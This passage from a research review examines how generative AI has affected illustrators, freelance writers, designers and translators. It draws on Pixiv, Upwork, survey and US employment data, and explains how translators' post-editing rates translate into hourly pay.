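Illustrators uploaded an estimated 10.1% less than they otherwise would have (β = −0.107, converted as 1 − e^−0.107), though allowing for chance, the fall could plausibly be between about 5% and 15%. For the average illustrator, a 10% fall is roughly one picture fewer every six months. The two groups' uploads had moved together before the launch, which makes the comparison more credible.

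The most prolific 1% of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15%, but the half who posted least increased theirs by 7%. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helps less experienced artists with sketches or details. Illustrators who regularly linked to places where they sold work reduced their posts by 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for other illustrators.

The study compares commercial illustrators with commercial comic artists. After the launch, commercial comic artists posted about 12% more relative to other comic artists, while commercial illustrators' posting held up about 6% better than that of other illustrators. Commercial illustrators therefore seem to have missed out on growth that commercial comic artists enjoyed, rather than to have stopped posting because it no longer paid.

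### Fewer bookmarks, especially for some characters

Viewers on Pixiv can bookmark a picture to save it to a personal collection. After the launch, illustrations received 28.5% to 32.4% fewer bookmarks per month than they would have if they had followed the same trend as comics. This comparison is slightly less reliable than the one for uploads, because bookmarks for comics and illustrations had already diverged in the two months before the launch. The researchers attribute the August gap to an unusually large Comic Market, a fair for self-published work.

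If AI images caused the fall, the fall should be largest in the franchises where they were most common. To test this, Kim and colleagues calculated a ratio for each franchise, dividing the number of AI illustrations posted per month after the launch by the number of illustrations posted per month before it. The ratio was around 0.6 for the video game *Genshin Impact*, among the highest, and close to zero for the series *Detective Conan*.

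According to the study's fitted line, illustrations from a franchise that scores 0.5 lose about 45% more of their bookmarks than those from a franchise with no AI images. The difference for uploads is only about 7%, and a relationship that strong would appear by chance about one time in thirteen. The evidence is therefore strong that AI images of the same characters drew attention away from human artists, but only suggestive that those artists responded by posting less.

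### Why comics were less affected

A comic character needs to look the same in every panel, but NovelAI couldn't keep characters consistent in 2022. It built each image partly from random noise, so the same request gave a different result each time. The researchers prompted it twice for a particular character playing the guitar in a business suit. Either picture would work as an illustration, but the guitar's fittings and the shirt's buttons differed between them.

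This protection has probably weakened since. 安井 and 沖, in *デジタル化に伴う漫画業界の変化*, describe a commercially successful manga for adults that was generated entirely by AI. They also report unease at publishers about AI titles making money while work that artists struggled over goes unsold. In a survey by the Japan Illustration Association, 76% of manga artists disliked AI, compared with 59% of illustrators, according to Unseen Japan's *20% of Japan's Manga Artists and Illustrators*.

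### Changing subjects and tags

Some illustrators moved away from the subjects that AI users favoured. Kim and colleagues looked at tags, the labels such as "black hair" or "school uniform" that help viewers find a picture. Before the launch, the 15% of illustrators whose usual tags were most popular with AI users took about 20% of their tags from the most AI-heavy group of tags. After the launch, this share fell by about two percentage points, while other illustrators used those tags slightly more.

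An illustrator can drop a tag without changing the picture, so this may partly be a change in labelling. Some of it may also be a statistical artefact, because people selected for using certain tags unusually often in one period will tend to use them less in the next, whatever happens in between.

Illustrators whose franchises attracted the most AI images also began to draw a wider range of franchises. An artist who had drawn only Pokémon might add Naruto, for example. The researchers interpret this as spreading risk, since AI users are less likely to flood every franchise at once. The average change was small, about one extra franchise a month for every 17 illustrators.

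### What uploads and bookmarks say about motivation and standing

An illustrator who has lost heart will probably post less, but so will one who moves to another site, spends more time on paid work or withholds pictures so that nobody can train a model on them. Kim and colleagues couldn't tell these reasons apart, because they couldn't see artists' activity elsewhere and didn't ask anyone how they felt.

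The method also leaves out the artists who may have been most discouraged. Artists remain in the data only until their last post, so someone who gave up on the day of the launch is not counted in the later figures. The 10% fall therefore covers only people who were still posting. If more illustrators than comic artists gave up altogether, the full effect was larger.

Bookmarks measure attention, which Kim and colleagues treat as both a reward in itself and a route to income. A viewer may respect an artist as much as before but bookmark fewer of her pictures because there is more to look at. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (Wei and Tyson, 2023) found that the number of new works posted to Pixiv each week rose by about half between October 2022 and May 2023, with no corresponding rise in views. If total views stay the same while the number of pictures grows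 by half, the average picture gets a third fewer views.

If every illustrator on Pixiv lost 30% of their bookmarks, their ranking wouldn't change, but some could lose a visible mark of success. Pixiv's popularity tags have fixed thresholds, such as "500 Users' Favorite", so a picture that would have collected 650 bookmarks would get 455 and miss the tag.

Comments are probably a better sign of respect than bookmarks, and in spring 2023 AI images attracted only 12% of comments on new work, compared with about a third of bookmarks. Human artists left about five times as many comments on human work as on AI work. Wei and Tyson also found that artists with old accounts were as active as before. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 10% fall, because their study had no comparison group and artists can remain active while posting less.

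Pixiv also protected artists' standing by ranking AI and human pictures separately from October 2022. In May 2023, after users complained and some left in protest, it banned the use of AI to imitate a particular artist's style and barred AI images from Fanbox, its subscription service. Kim and colleagues end their analysis before the May rules, so their results cover only the first six months and the technology of 2022.

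### A stock-image site and a photography site

Artists on Pixiv mostly compete for attention, while those on stock-image sites compete for sales. Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam studied a stock-image marketplace that began accepting labelled AI images in some categories in December 2022. In *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, Waikar (2025) reports that 78% more images arrived each month in those categories than in the others. The number of artists not using AI fell by 23%. Total sales rose by 39%, but sales of non-AI images fell.

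The average quality of the remaining non-AI images improved, and Goldberg infers that mostly weaker artists probably left. But on Pixiv, the most prolific illustrators cut back the most. These findings are compatible because prolific artists aren't necessarily better ones.

In 2020, before image generators were a serious rival to photographers, the photography site Unsplash released 25,000 of its users' photographs as training data for commercial AI. The timing helps separate the effect of using artists' work for training from the effect of competition. Photographers whose work was included later uploaded about 40% fewer pictures than comparable photographers whose work was not, and were more likely to leave the site, according to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*. They didn't post more on Instagram instead, and the drop in uploads grew after August 2022, when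 image generators became widely available.

Nobody asked these photographers for their reasons either, but they were three times as likely to join a paid Unsplash service that keeps pictures out of AI training, which looks more like protecting their work than losing interest in it. The same motive could explain some of the fall in uploads on Pixiv, but not the fall in bookmarks, because viewers decide what to bookmark.

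### Japanese artists' incomes

In May 2023, nearly 27,000 illustrators, photographers, writers and other creators in Japan answered an online survey, and 58.5% were worried about losing their jobs to AI (The Japan Times, 2023). One had already lost a contract with a client who said that AI could make pictures instantly, and another wrote of "despair from the heart".

Two later surveys asked people whether AI had reduced their income over the past year. The Freelance League of Japan released its results on 20 January 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Japanese artist earnings drop as generative AI rises*. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* details the losses. The newspaper Nikkei and the Freelance Association, a different organisation, published their results in May, and Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* summarises them.

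| | Freelance League | Nikkei and Freelance Association |
|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | October 2025 | March–April 2026 |
| Respondents | 24,991 | about 300 |
| Income fell because of AI | 12% | 22% |
| Income fell by about half or more | 2.7% | about 4% |

Much of the gap between 12% and 22% may come from what each survey counted. In the League's survey, 9.3% of respondents lost between 10% and 50% of their income and 2.7% lost more than half. These add up to 12%, which suggests that the League's figure excludes losses under 10%. The Nikkei figure seems to include a fall of any size.

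The League also had a broader sample. Amber V reports in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI "a serious threat"* that about 71% of its respondents draw for a living, including 54% who are illustrators. The rest work in other creative fields, whereas Nikkei surveyed visual artists and designers. The Nikkei survey also came five months later, when more clients may have switched to AI. Its sample is small enough that its 22% figure could be off by about five points either way by chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap.

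Both figures are compatible with the 46% found in Britain, because the British survey counted anyone who had ever lost a job to AI. An illustrator who loses one commission out of twelve and finds another to replace it would count in the British survey but not in the Japanese ones. We therefore can't tell from these surveys which country's illustrators are worse off.

In the Nikkei survey, 9% of respondents earned more because of AI and 49% saw no change. The most common explanation for a fall in income was that clients had replaced orders with AI (40%), followed by competitors' use of AI (24%). One illustrator in their forties said that companies had begun using AI for generic icons and simple designs, and that it could do a four-hour job in less than a tenth of the time. About 6% of respondents had decided to give up creative work or were considering it.

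Fear is far more common than measured loss. In the League's survey, 88.6% saw AI as a threat to their livelihood, while 12% had lost income. Respondents this hostile to AI had little reason to play down their losses, so the 12% is unlikely to be a large underestimate of the share who lost 10% or more of their income. But that figure covers only one year, and respondents fear for the years to come. Half of Nikkei's respondents expected their income to fall further within three years.

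Freelancers are often in a poor position to resist lower fees. AdverTimes (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 Japanese freelancers in all fields by the trade union confederation Rengo. Of these, 34.2% said clients set their fee without negotiation. Freelancers in creative jobs were the most likely to say AI was already affecting their field. Only 23.4% of all respondents felt they had good prospects as freelancers, down almost 12 percentage points since 2023.

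Some artists in Japan also have to prove that they did the work themselves. In the Nikkei survey, 24% said clients had required proof that they had not used AI. Unseen Japan reports that some publishers have rejected submissions because of flawed AI-detection software, so an artist can lose work because of AI even when the publisher wants human-made art.

### Chinese game illustrators since 2023

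Chinese game companies were among the first to replace illustrators' work with AI on a large scale. Amber Yu, a freelance illustrator, had earned $430 to $1,000 for a game poster, according to Game World Observer's account of her 2023 interview with the news site Rest of World. She began receiving fewer commissions in February 2023. Companies wanted her to fix small details in AI images instead, for a tenth of her old rate, according to 80 Level's *Two people could potentially do the work that used to be done*.

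A tenth of Yu's old rate is $43 to $100. To keep the same hourly pay, she would have to repair ten pictures in the time she used to spend painting one, and companies would have to send her ten times as many. Some British clients now ask illustrators for similar post-editing.

Rest of World also reported a 70% fall in illustration jobs in the industry. The figure circulated widely as a measure of AI's effect, but Kotaku attributes the fall to regulation as well. According to Futurism, China froze the licensing of new games in 2021, and the freeze put thousands of game companies out of business. Studios short of money had a strong reason to cut illustrators even without AI, and AI made the cuts easier. One artist who objected to the technology said "I have to eat" and still planned to train a model on her own art.

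The best evidence on what happened next comes from interviews. For *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 17 Chinese digital painters in 2021 and followed them for five years. Eleven were professionals at game studios, publishers or design firms. The group is far too small for meaningful percentages, but the researchers recorded the painters' views each year instead of relying on their memories later.

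In 2021 one painter thought of AI as a toy that could not threaten him. By the next year, many were calling its pictures garbage or soulless. *Where Does the Human End?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same group, describes how from 2022 to 2024 they began to give AI limited tasks such as backgrounds, rough sketches and drafts for clients. They often did so under pressure from peers and deadlines, and a painter could use AI for backgrounds while still refusing to call it an author.

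By 2025, some painters had settled on parts of a picture that only they would do, such as the face or the final pass, and built a way of working around them. This resembles a repaired professional identity, in which the painter gives up some tasks and keeps the ones that make the picture hers. Others described exhaustion and insecure work, or struggled to say what was left for a person to do. The researchers also compared cases in which a painter called AI efficient in 2023 and exploitative in 2025. A survey in 2023 would have counted such a painter as having adapted.

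In a 2025 Verge report reposted by Slashdot, an employee of a large Chinese shopping platform said, "It'd be easier to replace me if I didn't embrace [AI]." Designers at the platform edit AI images into finished work. People without training have also entered the trade. Lion Rock Tales' *The unseen creators* (2025) describes two brothers making a small online game with help from AI. One does the art and the other does the programming, and neither has formal training in his role.

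Game studios in Japan now seem to be making a similar change. Amber V (2026), in *Background and prop artists, assistant programmers cited as game industry jobs*, reports a survey of about 1,000 people who recruit for the Japanese industry. In the survey, 44.6% said AI had reduced openings for simpler art jobs, such as drawing backgrounds and props, and 45.9% said demand was growing for senior art directors who can correct and direct AI output. The survey recorded recruiters' impressions rather than the number of vacancies.

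Correcting AI images was badly paid piecework for Yu, but Japanese recruiters describe it as a job for senior staff. The difference is probably how much the person gets to decide. A director can reject a picture or change what it shows, while Yu's clients wanted only the details fixed.

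## Freelance writers and designers, and the US job figures

Online marketplaces record what clients buy from freelancers, which Pixiv's uploads and bookmarks can't show. On Upwork, one of the largest, a client posts a job such as editing a brochure or designing a logo. Freelancers apply, and the client picks one after looking at their hourly rates, past jobs and reviews. Several research teams have used such records to measure what happened after ChatGPT and the first popular image generators came out. Demand for writing and design fell within months, and freelancers with excellent track records seem to have lost at least as much work as the rest.

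The national US figures are harder to interpret. Artists' average earnings held up until at least 2024, but creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs since 2022, and the software company Adobe reports that job adverts for creative professionals are increasing. All three can be true because they cover different people and different years.

### Why marketplaces show displacement early

A company that starts using ChatGPT still has reasons to keep its copywriter, because ChatGPT can do only part of her job. She also goes to meetings, answers emails and knows the products. A client who buys product descriptions on Upwork, by contrast, can just not post the next job. The economists Xiang Hui and Oren Reshef, who study the site, explain in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that employment contracts adjust slowly to new technology, so early effects may not appear in ordinary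 employment statistics.

Marketplaces also keep unusually good records, so researchers can see when each contract began, what the freelancer charges and how previous clients rated her. But they can't see work she finds elsewhere. In the sample that Hui and Reshef used to study ChatGPT, freelancers earned an average of only $181 a month on Upwork, counting the many months when they earned nothing. For many of them, the site must be a sideline or one of several sources of clients.

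### Fewer jobs after ChatGPT and the image generators

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied about 80,000 Upwork freelancers between January 2022 and April 2023. They compared freelancers who sold writing, editing and proofreading with those in less affected occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Relative to the other group, writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their earnings by 5.2%, and the gap was still growing when the data ended.

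The researchers then repeated the test for the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, which came out in April and July 2022. Freelancers who sold design, image editing and art lost 2.1% of their jobs and 5.2% of their earnings. Because this test covered different people and an earlier date, an unrelated event in late 2022 is less likely to explain the fall among writers.

The 2% probably understates the lost work. In an average month, only about 18 in 100 freelancers in the sample started a job. ChatGPT's release reduced that number by 1.2 among writers, which is about 7% of 18. Hui and colleagues put the reduction at roughly 10%. The 2% is smaller because the formula used to handle months without jobs gives low percentages when most months are empty. The earnings figure is also approximate, because it depends partly on whether the formula counts earnings in dollars or cents. Other statistical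 methods gave broadly similar results, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

Counting the jobs that clients advertise gives larger numbers. In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs on a leading marketplace had fallen by 21% relative to posts for jobs that depend on manual skills. Their data cover 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023. According to The Decoder, posts for writing jobs alone fell by 30%, and those for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% after the image generators arrived, though a crisis in the games industry may have contributed to the fall in design work.

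A 17% fall in adverts doesn't mean the average designer's income fell by 17%, because some adverts never lead to a hire and clients often rehire someone they know. Hui and colleagues could include only freelancers whose profiles were still visible in April 2023, so their results omit anyone who had closed their account by then.

The evidence is less consistent for image work than for writing. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) points out that another early Upwork study, by Jing Liu and colleagues, found no comparable fall in image work. Liu's team thought the image tools of the time were too narrow. The studies also categorize jobs differently, which could account for some of the disagreement.

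### Which skills lost demand

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, studied more than 3 million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023. They used software to group the posts into 116 sets of related skills, then sorted these by what ChatGPT could do with them when it came out. A set counted as substitutable if someone without expertise could use a language model to do the work about as well as an expert. It counted as complementary if the work still needed an expert but a model could at least halve the expert's time. The rest counted as unaffected. GPT-4o did much of the sorting, and the researchers checked its answers.

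Posts for substitutable skills fell by 24% relative to unaffected ones. The whole market was growing at the time, and posts for unaffected skills rose by 17%, so the absolute fall for substitutable skills was smaller, at about 11%. The paper gives 7% because it adds the two percentages instead of multiplying the changes. Nearly all the loss was in jobs that clients expected to last three weeks or less.

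Within writing, demand fell most for routine texts. Job posts for company "about us" pages fell by 59% and those for property descriptions by 52%, compared with 20% for blog writing. Demand for fiction, editing and explainer video scripts did not fall significantly. Estimates for single skills are less reliable than the average, but the pattern is plausible because a client can probably tell within a minute whether an "about us" page is good enough, and few readers will compare it with a better one.

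The clients who still advertised this work did not offer significantly less for it, but the number of applicants per job rose by about 22%, almost entirely because there were fewer jobs. Writers therefore had to send more applications to get the same amount of work, and earnings figures don't measure the time they spent on unsuccessful ones.

Demand for complementary skills as a whole did not change significantly, but demand for building AI chatbots nearly tripled and demand for machine learning rose by about a quarter. These increases help programmers, but a copywriter can't easily move into either field.

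Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, found a similar pattern on the marketplace Freelancer.com. Of the 960,000 jobs that clients posted between ChatGPT's release and April 2024, only 1.7% involved generative AI. These jobs had larger budgets, but 69% had a software tag and only 14% a writing tag. The daily number of other posts fell about 40 times as fast as the number of AI-related posts rose, so the new work made up for very little of the lost work, whatever caused the decline.

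Zhu and colleagues also removed posts that forbade generative AI, and found only 135. Their search may have missed clients who asked for human work in other words. Even so, the customers who seek out handmade pictures from illustrators seem rare on a general marketplace.

### Why a good record did not protect freelancers

Hui and colleagues tested six measures of freelancers' skill and success, and none was clearly linked to smaller losses of work, although economists generally expect highly skilled workers to be safer from automation. The measures were past jobs, past income, the skill level of past jobs, Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, hourly rate and the success rate that clients reported. Several were linked to larger losses.

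Writers without the badge lost about 2% of their jobs and 5% of their earnings, while those with it lost about 4% and 13%. Among designers and other image workers, the badge made no clear difference, but people with higher past incomes lost more. A designer who had earned ten times as much as another lost roughly 2.5 percentage points more of her jobs. The coefficients in the paper's tables don't support the far steeper relationship with past income that its text describes.

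Some of the difference may come from how Hui and colleagues measured it. Freelancers with no record get few jobs, so they have few to lose. This particularly affects the comparison by success score, which is largely between established freelancers and people who had barely started. Scores vary so widely around their average of 62% that many freelancers must have had a score at or near zero. The researchers also saw badges, rates and success scores only as they stood in April 2023, after any losses had begun. They call the evidence for larger losses at the top "suggestive", which seems right. The finding that a good record gave no protection is stronger, because it holds across nearly all their measures.

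Hui and Reshef's main explanation is that AI makes freelancers' work more alike. Suppose a client needs a set of product descriptions. A top-rated writer charges $150 for work that is worth $300 to the client, and a beginner charges $80 for work worth $200. The client gains $150 by hiring the top-rated writer and $120 by hiring the beginner, so she hires the top-rated writer. Then both writers start using ChatGPT. The value of the beginner's work rises to $280, while the value of the top-rated writer's rises only to $310. The client now gains $200 from the beginner and $160 from the top-rated writer. Although the top-rated writer's work has improved and is still the better of the two, she has to cut her fee to below $110 to win the job back.

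This can't be the whole explanation. It implies that work moved from top freelancers to beginners, but freelancers without a badge lost work too. Some clients must have stopped hiring anyone. If the client in the example can produce descriptions worth $220 herself at almost no cost, she will hire neither writer. Top freelancers would then lose some work because clients use ChatGPT instead, and some because clients hire cheaper competitors.

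Hui and colleagues mention two other possible explanations. Highly rated freelancers may do different jobs that were easier to replace. They also charged more than others and did not cut their prices much after AI arrived, which would have made them the most expensive alternative to a nearly free tool. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Novices lost work too

Teutloff and colleagues report that demand for novices fell, which seems to contradict the finding about top freelancers. Clients on the marketplace they studied can state whether they want someone inexperienced and cheap, someone at an intermediate level, or a veteran. The change in posts after ChatGPT, relative to unaffected skills, depended on the kind of work:

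| Experience the client asked for | Substitutable work, such as writing | Complementary work, such as programming |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | −17% | −15% |
| Intermediate | −24% | −3% (could be chance) |
| Veteran | −26% | −4% (could be chance) |

Clients cut back on writing work at every level of experience, which agrees with Hui and colleagues' finding that a good record didn't help writers. The fall was slightly larger for veterans, though that difference could be chance. Complementary work was the only category in which novices alone lost out.

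A client who can get an acceptable blog post from ChatGPT doesn't need a writer of any level, but she can't build a web application that way, because somebody has to notice when the code is wrong. This may be why experience matters in coding but not in writing. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that firms give AI tools to their own junior staff, who can then do the simple coding that used to go to novice freelancers. The firms still hire veterans for the difficult parts.

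The studies also define experience differently. Hui and colleagues looked at freelancers' records, while Teutloff and colleagues looked at what clients asked for, and a novice may still win a job advertised for someone more experienced. Only about one post in ten was for a novice to begin with.

Payroll data for employees look more like the right-hand column of the table. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, found a 16% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. An experienced employee usually has knowledge of her firm that a model lacks, and does many tasks besides writing. A freelancer who sells individual articles has less of this protection, however experienced she is.

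### Reputation counts for less, and price for more

These early studies end in 2023. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, extend the evidence for Upwork to March 2026, with 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts. They scored each job category's exposure by the share of its tasks whose time a language model could cut by at least half. Translation scored highest. Contracts in the most exposed categories fell by about 7% relative to unexposed ones over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, and by 9.6% in the last year of data. The market had evidently not recovered from the early losses.

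Siddiq and Zhang also asked how clients decide whom to hire. For each quarter, they built a statistical model that predicted how many contracts a freelancer would get from four parts of her profile: how she describes herself, her education and work history, her reputation on the site, and her price. They then measured how much each part contributed to the prediction.

In the most exposed categories, the combined contribution of the first three parts fell by 7.8%, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. Some of that fall is arithmetic, since the four contributions must add up to predicted demand, and at least one has to fall when demand does. But this doesn't explain why the contribution of price rose, or why those of education and work history fell as much as that of self-description. Clients have an obvious reason to discount a well-written profile now that anyone can generate one,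 but that reason doesn't apply to a degree or five years of good reviews.

A more direct test compares freelancers whose profiles had attracted a lot of work before ChatGPT with those whose profiles hadn't. Demand for the first group, relative to the second, fell by 6.2% more in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones, and by 10.3% more in the final year. Demand also moved from expensive freelancers to cheaper ones. That shift was small enough to be chance over the whole period, but it reached 7.9% in the final year. If clients had started to treat a high price as a sign of quality, demand should have moved towards the expensive freelancers.

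Siddiq and Zhang collected the profiles in March 2026, so freelancers who had already closed their accounts are missing from the data, and prices and descriptions may have changed since the earlier contracts. The exposure scores cover only language models, so photography scores 0.02 out of 1 even though image generators compete directly with photographers. The study is therefore better evidence about writers and translators than about illustrators.

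Ratings and badges record clients' respect, so this is some of the best evidence on whether status still brings in work. It appears to bring in less than it did. Clients may admire a good writer's record as much as ever and still decide that a cheaper person with ChatGPT will do. A writer who still has high ratings but gets fewer offers can't easily tell whether clients have lost respect for her work or just don't need it. None of these studies asked freelancers how this affects their confidence.

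It also gives freelancers less reason to improve. A freelancer might once have accepted a low fee to get a good review, or spent unpaid months learning to write well, expecting to earn more later. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers who depend on AI can get into a spiral in which falling demand for their skills pushes them to rely on AI to keep up, and they learn less as a result. This is a hypothesis, but Siddiq and Zhang's results support its first step. Freelancers can't easily escape by refusing to use the tools. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, calls their position an "adoption bind" because they use the same tools that clients can use instead of hiring them.

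### Three sets of US figures

Marketplaces cover only a small part of creative work, so national figures should show whether the losses go further. Three recent sources give quite different impressions. Makridis's *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* summarises a 2026 study in the Journal of Cultural Economics that compares artistic occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Politano's *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026) counts jobs in film, publishing and other creative industries. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) counts job adverts.

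| | Makridis | Politano | Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Earnings, jobs and hours in artistic occupations | Jobs in creative industries | Online job adverts for creative professionals |
| Period | 2017 to 2024 | Four years to September 2026 | September 2025 and April 2026 |
| Main result | No clear fall in earnings; longer hours | Over 200,000 jobs lost | Adverts up 8% |
| Freelancers | Included in some of the data | Mostly missing | Mostly missing |

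Politano counts jobs by industry, meaning what the employer sells, rather than by occupation, meaning what the worker does. The count therefore includes an accountant at a film studio but not a graphic designer at a bank. If the studio closed, the accountant's job would drop out of the count, but if the bank replaced its designer with an image generator, the count wouldn't change.

### Artists' earnings and hours to 2024

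Makridis scores occupations' exposure to AI with the same index that Siddiq and Zhang used. Composers and music directors score 0.70, art directors about 0.50, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04. In official wage statistics, earnings in the more exposed occupations did very slightly better than in the less exposed ones, by an amount that could be chance. If AI had sharply reduced artists' pay by 2024, art directors should have done worse than dancers. Employment in some of the more exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023, but the differences were modest.

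Those wage statistics cover employees, so Makridis also used a large Census Bureau survey that includes the self-employed. In that survey, exposed artists' earnings rose a little in 2023, then lost part of that gain in 2024. Their working hours rose more clearly from 2022 and stayed high.

More hours can mean more paid work, or more effort for the same money. If an artist earns 2% more but works 6% longer, her pay per hour has fallen by nearly 4%. Makridis thinks artists are using AI mainly to generate ideas and try out variations, which could take up the extra time. But hours began to rise in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so it can't have started the increase.

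The result is evidence against a sudden collapse in pay, but it can't rule out smaller losses. Other events disrupted the less exposed occupations, as performers were still recovering from the pandemic and Hollywood actors were on strike for part of 2023. Average earnings, like the median for full-time illustrators, can also rise just because the lowest earners have left. An index for language models may understate the threat to illustrators, who mostly compete with image models.

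### The 200,000 lost jobs

Politano's total is large for a period without a general recession. About 50,000 of the jobs were lost in the most recent year. Film, television and sound recording lost more than 100,000 jobs, with film and television employment down by nearly a third, and publishing lost more than 70,000. That leaves perhaps 30,000 for all the other creative industries, including graphic design firms and broadcasters. Illustrators and designers can therefore account for only a small part of the total.

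Film and publishing both have other serious problems. Politano mentions mergers in Hollywood, production moving abroad and audiences moving to social media. Newspapers and magazines have been cutting jobs for decades. Between March 2022 and July 2023, the Federal Reserve also raised its main interest rate from near zero to over 5%, which made it more expensive to finance films and expand companies just as ChatGPT arrived.

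The timing also suggests that AI was not the main cause at first. The film industry was already losing many jobs in 2022 and 2023, when video generators couldn't yet produce usable scenes. AI is a more plausible cause of the recent losses, which have accelerated in the past few months. Politano notes that the downturn in graphic design is unusual after several calm years, so long-term decline is a less convincing explanation there than in newspapers.

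Politano's best evidence for an effect of AI is that every digital part of the creative industries is losing jobs while in-person entertainment keeps growing. The same contrast would probably have appeared without AI, because social media, like AI, can't replace a concert, and live events were recovering from the pandemic. Politano acknowledges that it is extremely difficult to prove how much of the job loss AI caused, partly because media companies avoid discussing their use of it.

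### Adobe's count of job adverts

Adobe sells Photoshop and other design software with AI features, mostly to the kind of creative professionals its report covers. It has a clear commercial interest in the conclusion that AI is redistributing creative work instead of replacing workers. The report compares about 10,500 US job adverts for creative professionals in September 2025 with about 11,300 in April 2026.

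These two numbers come from different sources. Adobe took the first set of adverts from the job site Indeed and two portfolio sites for designers, Behance and Dribbble. Indeed then changed its policy, so Adobe got the second set from a data company, Revelio Labs. The change of source could easily produce an 8% difference by itself. The full samples, from which Adobe picked out the adverts for creative professionals, shrank from about 28,000 to 25,000. September and April may also differ for seasonal reasons. Adobe's key findings begin with "Creative hiring is up," though Adobe discloses the change of source and warns that adverts aren't hires.

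The share of adverts that asked for AI skills rose from 10% to 15%, but this rise is also uncertain because the source changed. Adobe's interviews are more informative here because some of them go against the company's interest. Several creative workers said they were doing fewer social media jobs because clients now generated the pictures themselves. That loss wouldn't appear in adverts for permanent staff, but it resembles the fall in short jobs that Teutloff and colleagues found.

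### How much can be attributed to AI

The marketplace studies provide the strongest evidence that AI caused a loss of work. Demand fell far more for "about us" pages than for fiction, and translation between Western European languages fell more than translation from Arabic and Hebrew. Both differences match what ChatGPT did well at the time. Higher interest rates could have hurt writers more than other freelancers, for example if start-ups cut their marketing first, but they can't easily explain either difference. It is therefore reasonable to attribute to AI most of the relative fall in routine writing, which is between several per cent and a third depending on the measure. Image work probably fell too, but the size of that fall is much less certain.

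None of the national sources supports a similar estimate. Nobody has a good way to tell how many of the 200,000 lost jobs AI displaced. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR, concludes that AI's effect on total US employment is probably small so far. A small total effect is compatible with severe losses in a few small occupations.

Steady average earnings are also compatible with the marketplace results. Suppose 15 of every 100 designers live mainly on short online jobs and lose a fifth of their income, while the other 85 lose nothing. If they all started on similar incomes, average earnings would fall by 3%, which could easily go unnoticed in a national survey. Makridis's data also end in 2024, before the largest changes that Siddiq and Zhang found on Upwork, which came after March 2025.

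## Translators and copywriters who correct machine text

Translation was the most exposed to language models of the job categories that Siddiq and Zhang scored on Upwork. Researchers can count lost jobs in marketplace records, but many translators still have work and spend much of it correcting machine translations for a little over half the old rate. Some copywriters now do the same with ChatGPT drafts.

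Translators have the longest experience of correcting machine text. Neural machine translation, which learns from large collections of translated text, arrived in 2016, six years before ChatGPT.

### How post-editing works

A translation agency runs a client's document through a machine translation system, then sends the original and the draft to a freelance translator. She reads each sentence in both languages and decides whether to keep the machine's version, repair it or start again. She also has to keep terms consistent and catch sentences that read well but mean something different from the original.

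Agencies usually set a translator's fee per word before she knows how bad the machine draft is. Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Lost in compensation*, surveyed 176 freelance translators in Belgium and 194 in Switzerland. Of the 79 agency post-editing arrangements that Belgian respondents described, 63 paid by the word, although most translators thought an hourly rate would be fairer. In about 80% of cases the agency also paid less for sentences that resembled earlier translations in its database. According to Girletti and Lefer's *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (2025), some agencies expect translators to correct certain passages without pay.

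### When a lower rate means lower pay

Belgian agencies paid a median of €0.09 a word for translation and €0.05 for post-editing, so a translator has to post-edit 1.8 times as fast as she translates to earn the same hourly pay. The example below applies these rates to a 3,000-word document, using invented speeds.

| | Fee | Words per hour | Hours | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | €270 | 500 | 6.0 | €45 |
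| Post-editing, 40% faster | €150 | 700 | 4.3 | €35 |
| Post-editing, 80% faster | €150 | 900 | 3.3 | €45 |
| Post-editing, 130% faster | €150 | 1,150 | 2.6 | €57.50 |

Real speeds vary at least this much. Translators at TranslateMedia got through 66% more words per hour on average when they post-edited. The gain was 130% from English into French, but from English into Swedish they were 7% slower. At the Belgian median rates, a translator would earn 8% less per hour with the average gain and 28% more with the French gain, while the Swedish result would nearly halve her pay. TranslateMedia tended to use post-editing for well-structured, repetitive texts, so some of the extra speed probably came from easier material. Better machine drafts may have raised speeds since.

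Those speeds also leave out the time a translator spends reading instructions and looking things up. Suppose this takes an hour for the 3,000-word document, whether she translates it herself or edits a machine draft. She then earns €270 for seven hours of translation work, or about €39 an hour. To earn the same hourly rate from post-editing, she has to finish in 3.9 hours, which leaves 2.9 for editing the text. She must therefore edit at more than twice her translating speed, rather than 1.8 times.

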